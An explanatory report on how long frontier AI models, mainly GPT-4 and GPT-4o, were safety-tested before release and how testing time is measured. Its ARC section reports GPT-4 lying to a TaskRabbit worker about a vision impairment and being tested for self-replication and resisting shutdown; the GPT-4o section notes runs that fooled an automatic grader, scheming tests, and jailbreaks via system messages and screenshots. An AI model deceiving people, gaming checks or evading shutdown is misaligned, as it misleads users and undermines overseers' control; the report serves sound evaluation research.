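# How long frontier AI models were safety-tested before release, from GPT-4 to the 2025 launches

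## What counts as testing time, and why its length matters

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as a GPT model from OpenAI, a Claude model from Anthropic or a Gemini model from Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model to the public, these companies test it for safety, and outside organisations often do too. Between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and the end of 2025, the reported length of this testing fell from months to weeks, and for some releases to days.

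Figures for testing time are hard to compare because the developers, outside testers and journalists who report them count different things. Some count from the day the main training ended, while others count only the days on which somebody ran a test.

### The tests and the testers

Refusal tests are the easiest to repeat. Once a developer has the questions and a grading program, it can rerun them on each new version with little extra work. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on two models released in April 2025, describes a standard set of requests that a model should refuse and a harder "challenge" set that OpenAI made to measure further progress. A program scores the answers. OpenAI also checks that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests.

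A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and someone may later find a wording that gets the answer out. A second kind of test, the dangerous-capability evaluation, therefore measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or act autonomously. techUK (2024), a British trade association, lists the main techniques. One is red teaming, in which experts try to break the model's safeguards or make it misbehave. Another is the uplift study, in which the British government's AI Safety Institute has novices or computer science undergraduates use an AI model and measures whether it makes them better at potentially harmful tasks. Testers have to recruit these people and wait for them to do the tasks, so faster computers don't shorten an uplift study by much. A third is the agent evaluation, in which, according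 to the institute, testers examine systems that make longer-term plans, work semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers.

The UK's AI Safety Institute is one of several external evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models. Its mission, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are shortened to UK AISI. Its American counterpart, US AISI, became CAISI in June 2025. Evaluators outside government include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

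At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. The AI Safety Institute then began doing so, and its first subjects included chemical, biological and cyber-attack capabilities. The agreement gave it no power to block a release, and it says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

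Developers report their safety testing in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, for example, says the company ran extensive safety evaluations before release and found no significant increase in risk over its existing models. The length of such testing is often not public. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the publicly known periods of outside access, and notes that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length, so the known cases may not represent the industry. The list also calls for caution because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The blogger made spot checks and corrections, and refers readers to the original documents for anything they need verified.

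A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Developers often keep changing a model while others test it, so evaluators may get a checkpoint that differs from the version the public later uses. Evaluators' access also varies a lot. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guard rails) and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

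Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. A model may fail a task only because it misread the format a tool expects, so testers have to work out whether a failure shows a real limit. METR warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that finding and correcting such failures can take a lot of work, and that the result may still underestimate the model's ability.

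### Four lengths for one release

People speak of a model's testing window, meaning the time in which anyone tests it for safety before release. The phrase can stand for any of these:

- Elapsed time runs from the end of the model's main training to its public release.
- The internal evaluation period is the time in which the developer's own staff run the tests that decide whether the model may go out.
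- The access window opens when an outside evaluator first gets the model, and closes when the evaluator loses access or the developer releases the model.
- Active testing time is the days or hours that evaluators spend testing.

A hypothetical release shows how much the length of testing depends on what is counted. The developer finishes main training on March 3 and spends eight weeks on further training that shapes how the model behaves. On April 28, its staff begin the tests that release depends on. An outside evaluator gets a checkpoint on Tuesday, May 12, and spends the rest of that week connecting it to its test software. The evaluator starts testing on Monday, May 18. On Thursday, May 21, the developer sends a newer checkpoint, and the evaluator spends that day and Friday repeating its most important tests. On May 26, the evaluator submits its findings and loses access, and the developer's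 staff finish their own tests. The developer releases the model to the public on June 2.

| Measure | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | March 3 | June 2 | 91 days |
| Internal evaluation period | April 28 | May 26 | 28 days |
| Access window | May 12 | May 26 | 14 days |
| Active testing time (outside evaluator) | May 18 | May 22 | 5 days |

The developer could correctly say that three months passed between training and release, and the evaluator could correctly complain of having only five days to test. Comparing an older model's elapsed time with a newer model's active testing time is therefore misleading. If both releases had followed exactly this calendar, the comparison would show a fall of about 95 per cent even though nothing had changed.

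None of the four measures is the "true" figure. Elapsed time favors the developer because it may include weeks when nobody tested anything. Active testing time leaves out planning and writing up, and it doesn't show how many people were testing, though twenty people can do much more in five days than two can. Access windows are the figures that outside evaluators publish most often, but miclchen warns that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. In that list, for example, CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and red teaming took at least two or three days of it.

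### What more time allows

The fullest treatment of the question, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), classifies outside access by how deeply evaluators can get into the model, how much the developer tells them and how long they have. It argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They can get a rough idea of what the model can do by trying basic prompts, doing some red teaming and running public benchmarks. But they usually don't have time to design a new test or adapt an old one, build a scaffold for the model (the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory) or repeat the tests that failed.

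The main worry is a false negative, where a model has a dangerous ability and the tests miss it. If a model succeeds at a harmful task on one attempt in fifty, an evaluator who tries the task 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it succeed (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). With 200 attempts, that chance drops to about 2 per cent. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel, so up to a point they can spend more on computing instead of taking more time. This helps less if they discover just before the deadline that a broken tool spoiled most of the runs.

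More time also makes evaluators less likely to overstate a danger. Charnock and colleagues point out that this error is less likely when evaluators can re-run tests and know more about the model. Their comparison assumes the same number of staff throughout, so more weeks mean more expert hours. It is a judgement based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and conversations with experts, not an experiment in which one team had a model for a week and another had it for a month. Their paper does not establish how many dangerous abilities short testing has missed in practice.

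METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, took two weeks, according to miclchen's list. METR ran the model on 170 tasks for which it had estimates of how long a person needs, then fitted a curve to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

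METR's staff then reviewed many of the failed runs by hand. Some failures looked real, but others came from faulty tasks that had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools the model lacked. Excluding seven such tasks raised the estimate by 28 per cent, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR reasonably gives this increase little weight, because the new figure is well within the original margin of error, the same correction raises the earlier GPT-5's score by just as much, and checking only the failures biases the result upwards. It still judged the risk to be low. METR also tried other scaffolds in case they brought out more ability. They seemed to do worse, but METR could not complete a perfect like-for-like comparison during the assessment, which it attributed to infrastructure.

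METR was able to do a fair amount of checking in two weeks, but it had already built its tasks, collected its human timings and recorded GPT-5's results, and it was testing whether the new model was a small step beyond the old one. A model with some unfamiliar ability would need new tests, and Charnock and colleagues say a short period rules out developing them. Even the lowest of their three levels of access, which they think might suit minor updates, comes with at least 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for these models treats that as the minimum appropriate for most evaluations.

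Testing time also interacts with the information and access that evaluators get. Detailed documentation of how the developer trained the model is of little use to an evaluator with four days to read it, but deeper access can make up for part of a short schedule. For example, if the developer reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, evaluators need fewer samples to estimate how often it would give a certain answer. Charnock and colleagues recommend offering deeper access when a company can't allow more weeks of testing, though they add that evaluators typically need more time to use it.

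### What longer testing costs

Longer testing periods may delay a release, and they make more work for the developer, whose employees have to oversee outside evaluators for as long as they have access. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from third-party assessments in other industries, where a company can appoint one liaison to run the whole exercise. They also suggest following common standards so that each new evaluation needs less negotiation. They think the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burden.

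A changing model is harder to deal with. Over 20 business days, they note, a developer may change the model so much that the evaluators' version differs too much from the one released to the public. The company can freeze the model, but then finished work has to wait. Or it can send new checkpoints as they appear, and the evaluators must decide which results still hold and which tests to rerun. In the invented calendar above, the evaluator had the model for two weeks and spent two days testing the newer version. Doubling the access window would not have helped much if the new checkpoint had still arrived three working days before the end.

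### The change in US policy in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the US government's 2023 executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, one of 78 actions of the previous administration that he cancelled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made American "dominance" in AI the aim of policy and required officials to review everything the government had done under the 2023 order. If Washington's turn away from AI safety affected how long companies test their models, testing periods should change with the releases from early 2025 onwards, unless they were already shrinking.

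## GPT-4: seven months between training and release, August 2022 to March 2023

When people say that AI companies used to test their models for months, they usually have GPT-4 in mind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023. OpenAI doesn't give the day in August, so the gap was between 195 and 225 days. It was probably closer to 225, because OpenAI also writes that it had been working on the model and its launch plan "since early August".

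The training that GPT-4 had finished by August was the first and main stage, in which the model learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI spent the following months fine-tuning it, or training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. So the version released in March didn't exist yet in August, and OpenAI was still building the model while testing it.

### What OpenAI meant by six months

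OpenAI has described this period in several ways. In its launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, it wrote of "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4". On a product page, *GPT-4* (2023), it wrote of six months "making GPT-4 safer and more aligned". In the system card, it described six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and added in a footnote that some of the work, such as safety tests of earlier checkpoints, had started before then. An earlier version of the system card's sentence gave eight months instead of six.

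None of these phrases means six months of testing. Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developer wants, and OpenAI used the testing to find what it still had to fix. Later accounts dropped the distinction between alignment and testing. When the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers were getting only days with newer models, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted this with GPT-4's "six months of testing."

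In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to probe early versions of GPT-4. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. Their findings helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build and which safeguards worked best. OpenAI retrained the model and ran further rounds of red teaming as it added new safeguards.

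OpenAI used some of the red team's prompts to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One of its main tools for this was a copy of GPT-4 that graded the answers of the model being trained. The grader used rules written by people to sort each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be harmless.

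OpenAI's results refer mainly to two versions. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, while "GPT-4-launch" was the version released to the public. When asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home with kitchen supplies, GPT-4-early complied and GPT-4-launch refused. OpenAI says the outside experts used GPT-4-early, other early versions and some forerunners of GPT-4-launch, but it does not list GPT-4-launch itself. OpenAI's own staff ran an adversarial test of GPT-4-launch on March 10, four days before the release. That is the only test of the launch version that OpenAI dates, though it had tried several similar versions in the weeks before.

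### What the testers found

The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research without losing accuracy. It readily re-engineered some harmful compounds that were already public, but they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Its longer answers were more often wrong or too vague to use. The cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some weaknesses in a short piece of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It wrote convincing phishing emails when given background on the target.

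Some safety tests took preparation. In one chemistry experiment, a red teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a leukemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that were for sale. The red teamer ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had required a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not say why. A tester who only typed questions into a chat window would have missed this ability, because GPT-4 needed the tools.

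OpenAI reports that GPT-4 at launch was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of text snippets that tend to prompt toxic output, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. But these figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the months of testing and retraining. OpenAI calls the safeguards "limited" and "brittle". One of the most effective ways to get around the launch version's safeguards was to put instructions in the system message, the text that sets up the model's role before a conversation starts.

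### The Alignment Research Center's tests

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wrote a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down, all on its own.

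The smaller tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. In the best-known task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

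ARC concluded that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. This is less reassuring about the version OpenAI released, which ARC never had. The released model could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, and OpenAI says that shortcomings of this kind had limited the earlier versions. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model for the tasks, which might have brought out more ability. OpenAI says that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4-launch. OpenAI released the model anyway, and ties no change in it to ARC's results. The one test of whether the model could act autonomously was therefore still preliminary at release, seven months after training.

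### Ten to forty hours each

The best evidence on active testing time comes from *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the experts who tested GPT-4. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

At 10 to 40 hours each, the 50 experts spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total on GPT-4, equivalent to about three months to a year of full-time work for one person. If OpenAI paid them all $100 an hour, their fees came to between $50,000 and $200,000. Over six months, each expert averaged about 23 minutes to an hour and a half a week with the model.

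This is a rough estimate because the range comes from interviews with only some of the group, OpenAI's own staff did more testing, and it is unclear whether the total includes ARC's hours. Still, a company that wanted only to match GPT-4's expert hours would need far less than the "six months". Thirteen people working full time could do 500 hours in a week, and fifty could do 2,000.

Testers had enough time to see the model change. Lauren Kahn, who examined how it might help with cyberattacks on military systems, was surprised at first by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers later found that its answers had become considerably safer over the test period. Roya Pakzad, who tested it in English and Farsi, found that even later versions showed overt stereotypes about marginalised communities. Testers can make observations like these only if they come back after the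 developer has retrained the model, no matter how many hours they spend on each version.

Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. With access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found a place that could make it. Murgia writes that findings like this allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the public version. Many testers thought the safety assessment was rigorous. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more robust tests before anyone connected such a system to the internet. Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that testing had to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use.

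### The dangers found after two months

A stronger argument for long testing came out two years later, in the Financial Times report of April 2025. Two accounts of the report differ slightly, but both indicate that at least one person with knowledge of the testing said some worrying capabilities came to light only after about two months. Windows Central cites one person familiar with the matter, calls the capabilities dangerous, and says testers had "up to six months". TechBriefly (2025) cites "sources", says testers had six months, and writes that "concerning capabilities were only discovered after two months". Neither names the capabilities.

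If that is right, a test run at the same pace would have missed them if it had ended after a week or two. But if the experts spread their hours evenly, each had spent only about 3 to 13 hours on GPT-4 by the end of the second month. A full-time team might have got as far in a few days, unless finding them depended on tools that somebody had to build first, an expert whom OpenAI recruited late, or a newer version of the model. Without knowing what the testers found and how, nobody can tell whether the findings required months of elapsed time or only enough hours of work.

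### Bing had GPT-4 first

The public could use GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, and Fortune (2023) reported that it would reach millions of users within weeks. Microsoft (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind the new Bing. The preview opened between 160 and 190 days after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, five weeks before OpenAI's own release.

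OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Soon after launch, the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited users to five turns.

Some people may have had GPT-4 even earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a public test there in November 2022, with similar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times (republished by the NZ Herald) that some OpenAI employees believed a Bing test in India that year contained GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", but this does not establish which model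 it was using two years later. If those employees were right, members of the public were using GPT-4 while the red team was still testing it.

The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021 and that the companies applied them to GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought such safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

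### Image input waited until September 2023

OpenAI held back GPT-4's ability to take images as input for longer than the rest of the model. It left images out of its March 2023 safety report and did not make the feature broadly available until September. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says that training of this version ended in 2022, so at least about nine months passed between the end of training and broad release.

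From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tried the feature in an app from Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for them. They reported basic mistakes, such as a confident description of a dish that wasn't on the menu. These mistakes became rarer and less severe during the trial. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. More than a thousand other testers used the feature over three months, and OpenAI sampled their requests to see how they were using it, for example to identify strangers or get medical advice.

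Outside experts separately tested how the model handled images. Doctors and others with medical training found that it could read one scan correctly and then misread another of the same kind, and OpenAI declared it unfit for any medical use. Users could also get around the safeguards in a new way, by putting forbidden instructions in a screenshot. To test for this, OpenAI converted a large collection of known text attacks into screenshots. It added safeguards until the system refused every request in a set of disallowed prompts, which it had also converted into screenshots.

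A trial with 16,000 users is hard to place on a timeline with a single release date, because the app's users had already had the feature for months while it was still in testing for most people.

### Is GPT-4 a fair baseline?

| Measure | GPT-4 (text) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 195–225 days to the official release, or 160–190 to the Bing preview |
| Internal evaluation period | Length not published; last dated test four days before release |
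| Access window | About six months for the red team as a whole, according to Murgia |
| Active testing time | 10–40 hours per outside expert, or roughly 500–2,000 hours in all |

Later models would probably need less testing time than GPT-4. OpenAI built much of its testing system while it tested GPT-4, including the automatic tests and the grading rules, and could reuse them. It was also learning from ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, halfway through the period. GPT-4 was a big step up from GPT-3.5, so testers had more unfamiliar behaviour to explore than they would in a small update.

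OpenAI also gives a reason for its six months of safety work before launch that has little to do with finding faults. It writes that it feared a race between developers that would lower safety standards. It asked expert forecasters how its choices might affect such a race, and they predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow it. OpenAI explains why a quiet launch might not help much, but in that passage it doesn't say why it didn't wait longer. The forecasters were predicting the effect on the race, not judging whether GPT-4 needed six more months of testing.

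These points only partly justify shorter testing. A chemist still has to connect each new model to tools, and somebody still has to think of the dangerous use that nobody has tested. Testers also have more to look for in more capable models. GPT-4's testing wasn't deep enough to be much of a standard either, since ARC didn't have the final version and couldn't fine-tune the model.

GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable baseline for elapsed time and for how long outside experts could return to a changing model, but a poor one for the amount of testing. Each of GPT-4's outside experts put in one to five working days, which is the figure to compare with a later evaluator's five days of work.

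## GPT-4o: one week of catastrophic-risk tests, spring 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in longer documents, in November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo is not in miclchen's list of publicly known access periods. Reports on its safety review are about whether the model had to have one.

*OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey. Hagey reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying this. Windows Central mentions a screenshot of the exchange, purportedly from Murati's Slack account.

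Murati gave similar evidence under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Dupré doesn't name the model, but the details fit GPT-4 Turbo. thezvi assumes that OpenAI did skip the review and calls that decision "not crazy", objecting only to the alleged lie. Hagey also reports that Altman claimed the joint board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, but Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, found that it had approved only one.

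Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. In a passage of the model's technical report that miclchen quotes, Google writes that outside groups had a checkpoint from that month for "a number of weeks", which could mean two weeks or ten. They had black-box access, so they could send the model prompts and read its answers but couldn't look inside it. Some of those weeks may have come after the model's introduction, since the checkpoint also dates from February.

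### The Preparedness Framework

On December 18, 2023, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with "catastrophic" risks from its models. Firstpost describes these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. A preparedness team led by Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would send monthly reports to a new internal Safety Advisory Group, which would make recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his executives would decide whether to release a model. But the board could hold back a model they had judged safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

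According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), staff test a model for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. They rate each risk low, medium, high or critical, and the model's overall rating is the worst of the four. On the web version of the card, OpenAI states that it can release a model only if the rating is medium or below once safeguards are in place. It can continue developing a model rated high, but not one rated critical.

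These rules settle which results block a release and who makes the decision. None of them sets a minimum number of days for testing.

### The tests before May 13

GPT-4o, short for GPT-4 Omni, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework. The model uses a single neural network to handle text, images, audio and video, so users can speak to it. Murati presented it in a live webcast on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's I/O developer conference.

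According to OpenAI insiders quoted in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), Google's conference largely determined GPT-4o's launch date. They said OpenAI knew that Google was about to preview a model with similar abilities and wanted to draw attention away from it. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date couldn't change. OpenAI denies that a competitor set its schedule and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

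The Washington Post first reported on the testing in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new catastrophic-risk tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The testers compressed the tests into one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

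A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that the testing time was "squeezed" but sufficient to complete the tests, and that the team was rethinking its whole way of working. Afterwards, he said, the team's reaction was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She added that the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and had committed to allowing more time in future.

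The critics and the company's representative agree that the internal evaluation period for these tests lasted one week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. Their agreement makes the length one of the better-supported figures in this history.

Much of the work came before the week of testing. In April the preparedness representative saw that time would be tight and agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals in the weeks before launch so it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

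OpenAI published the results in the system card on August 8. It writes that it ran such tests throughout development, with "a final sweep" before launch. That sweep is probably the week of testing that the Post reported, but OpenAI doesn't date the individual tests, so some results may come from other weeks.

In the cybersecurity test, GPT-4o tried 172 hacking puzzles ten times each, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. A company with enough computers can run those 1,720 attempts in parallel in a few days. GPT-4o solved 19 per cent of the high-school puzzles, none of the college-level ones and 1 per cent of the professional ones.

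For the biology test, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about making a biological threat, and randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. OpenAI could shorten a study like this by booking many participants for the same few days, which may be why it had evaluators in different cities. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's biological risk low.

To test autonomy, OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks such as installing an open-source language model on a rented server. It completed some of the steps but never a whole task in 100 trials. If its true success rate had been 3 per cent, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so there were enough trials to rule out frequent success with the tools and prompts OpenAI used. A few runs passed the automatic grader, and only a manual check showed that the model hadn't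 done the task. For example, it had set up a web server that looked right but didn't get its answers from the language model, which the task required.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that researchers had been given nine days to test GPT-4o, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results, according to Beebom's summary. Slashdot's summary of the same story, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, mentions employees' complaints about inadequate safety testing. A source familiar with the rollout separately gave Kahn and colleagues the figure of nine days and called the process "definitely rushed". The Journal's nine days and the Post's week may well be the same period, counted from different starting points.

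Anyone who really worked 20 hours on each of those nine days put in 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, while GPT-4's outside experts had each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months. But exhausted testers are more likely to miss something, and longer days don't give them time to think about an odd result and come back to it later.

### Did GPT-4o exceed the limit for persuasion?

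Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI's testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch, though the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe to release. According to their source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's own threshold for persuasion. The researcher told colleagues that the risk might be high, not medium as OpenAI had stated. Under the framework, OpenAI could not have released a model rated high.

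OpenAI responded that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It stood by the medium rating and its "deliberate and empirical safety process", and said hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May.

In its published test of text persuasion, OpenAI compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, measuring how much each changed people's opinions on political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the model had "marginally" crossed from low into medium risk.

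On these figures, the model was near the bottom of the medium band and far from high. If the researcher is right, the later test must have measured something the first one missed. OpenAI has described the flaw only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which test was better. The model's safe use by hundreds of millions of people is weak evidence either way, because people don't usually report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief. Beebom adds that researchers "worked on the fix" after release, which could mean a change to the model or to the test.

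Even if OpenAI is right about the flaw, the launch depended on a rating that its staff were still arguing over afterward. The fallback plan could have helped only if an alarming result had arrived before May 13. The Safety Advisory Group had been warned that it would have little time to review the results.

Some persuasion tests are also hard to fit into a week. For GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Some listened to a recording of the model or talked with it, and others did the same with a human voice. The model's recordings shifted opinions 78 per cent as much as the human ones, and its conversations 65 per cent as much. When OpenAI surveyed opinions again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared. Waiting for that second survey would alone have taken the whole week before launch. OpenAI could leave the voice study out of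 that week because it wasn't releasing the voice feature yet.

### Ten weeks of red teaming

According to OpenAI's system card, outside red teamers had access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that period were before the launch and six were after it. The more than 100 red teamers came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages.

OpenAI ran this work in four phases. In the first, ten people tested early checkpoints that accepted text and audio, but they could test only one exchange at a time. Thirty people then tested versions with early safeguards and image input. In the third phase, 65 people tested later versions in longer conversations. In the fourth, another group of 65 tested near-final versions through the iPhone app.

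This is consistent with the Post's account. OpenAI's staff ran a set of catastrophic-risk tests during the week, while the ten weeks were part of the period when outside red teamers had access to the model. OpenAI asked the red teamers to concentrate on risks that came with speech, such as voice imitation, whereas most of the catastrophic-risk tests covered text and images.

Coverage of the Post's story blurred the distinction between catastrophic-risk tests and other safety testing. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* (2024) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week* both refer to safety testing in general, so a reader could easily conclude from the headlines that nobody had tested GPT-4o before May.

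The red teamers found faults that a week of predefined tests might not have revealed. On rare occasions, the model began speaking in the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI responded with a program that compares the model's voice with the approved ones and ends the conversation if it matches none of them.

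OpenAI also had enough time to retrain the model and measure the change. An early version correctly refused to identify a person by voice 83 per cent of the time, and the deployed version 98 per cent. When a user asked about sensitive traits such as a speaker's accent, the share of correct responses rose from 60 to 84 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this improvement came before May 13, or how many hours each person spent on the model.

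METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their results came too late to affect the launch. METR ran the model on 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo judged the model unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming", by which it means gaming human oversight in pursuit of a goal.

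### Was this less testing than GPT-4 had?

| Measure | GPT-4 (text) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 195–225 days to the official release | Unknown |
| Internal evaluation period | Length not published | One week, or nine days in other reports, for the final catastrophic-risk tests |
| Access window | About six months for the red team | About ten weeks before launch for the red team, mainly on speech; METR and Apollo after launch |
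| Active testing time | 10–40 hours per outside expert | Not published for the red team; reports of 20-hour days for staff |

GPT-4's six months and GPT-4o's one week are not directly comparable, because the first was a period of outside access and the second was a period of internal evaluation. There is no earlier figure to compare with the week, since GPT-4o was the framework's first major use. The final version of GPT-4o may have had more testing for dangerous capabilities than the final version of GPT-4, whose only dated test took place four days before release. OpenAI also used specially trained versions of GPT-4o to draw out its abilities, which the Alignment Research Center could not do when it tested GPT-4.

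The access window shrank from about six months for GPT-4 to about ten weeks for GPT-4o, a comparison that is closer to like for like. Outside testers assessed autonomy before GPT-4's release but after GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had about twice as many red teamers, which may have made up for some of the lost time, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing how many hours they worked.

A smaller step in ability might justify a shorter test. GPT-4o only matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. Many employees expected it to pass, and METR's later result suggests they were right about autonomy. But the framework was meant to replace such expectations with measurement, and the new abilities were mostly in speech. OpenAI took longer with speech, and the new voice mode was still in a limited trial in August, five months after red teaming began.

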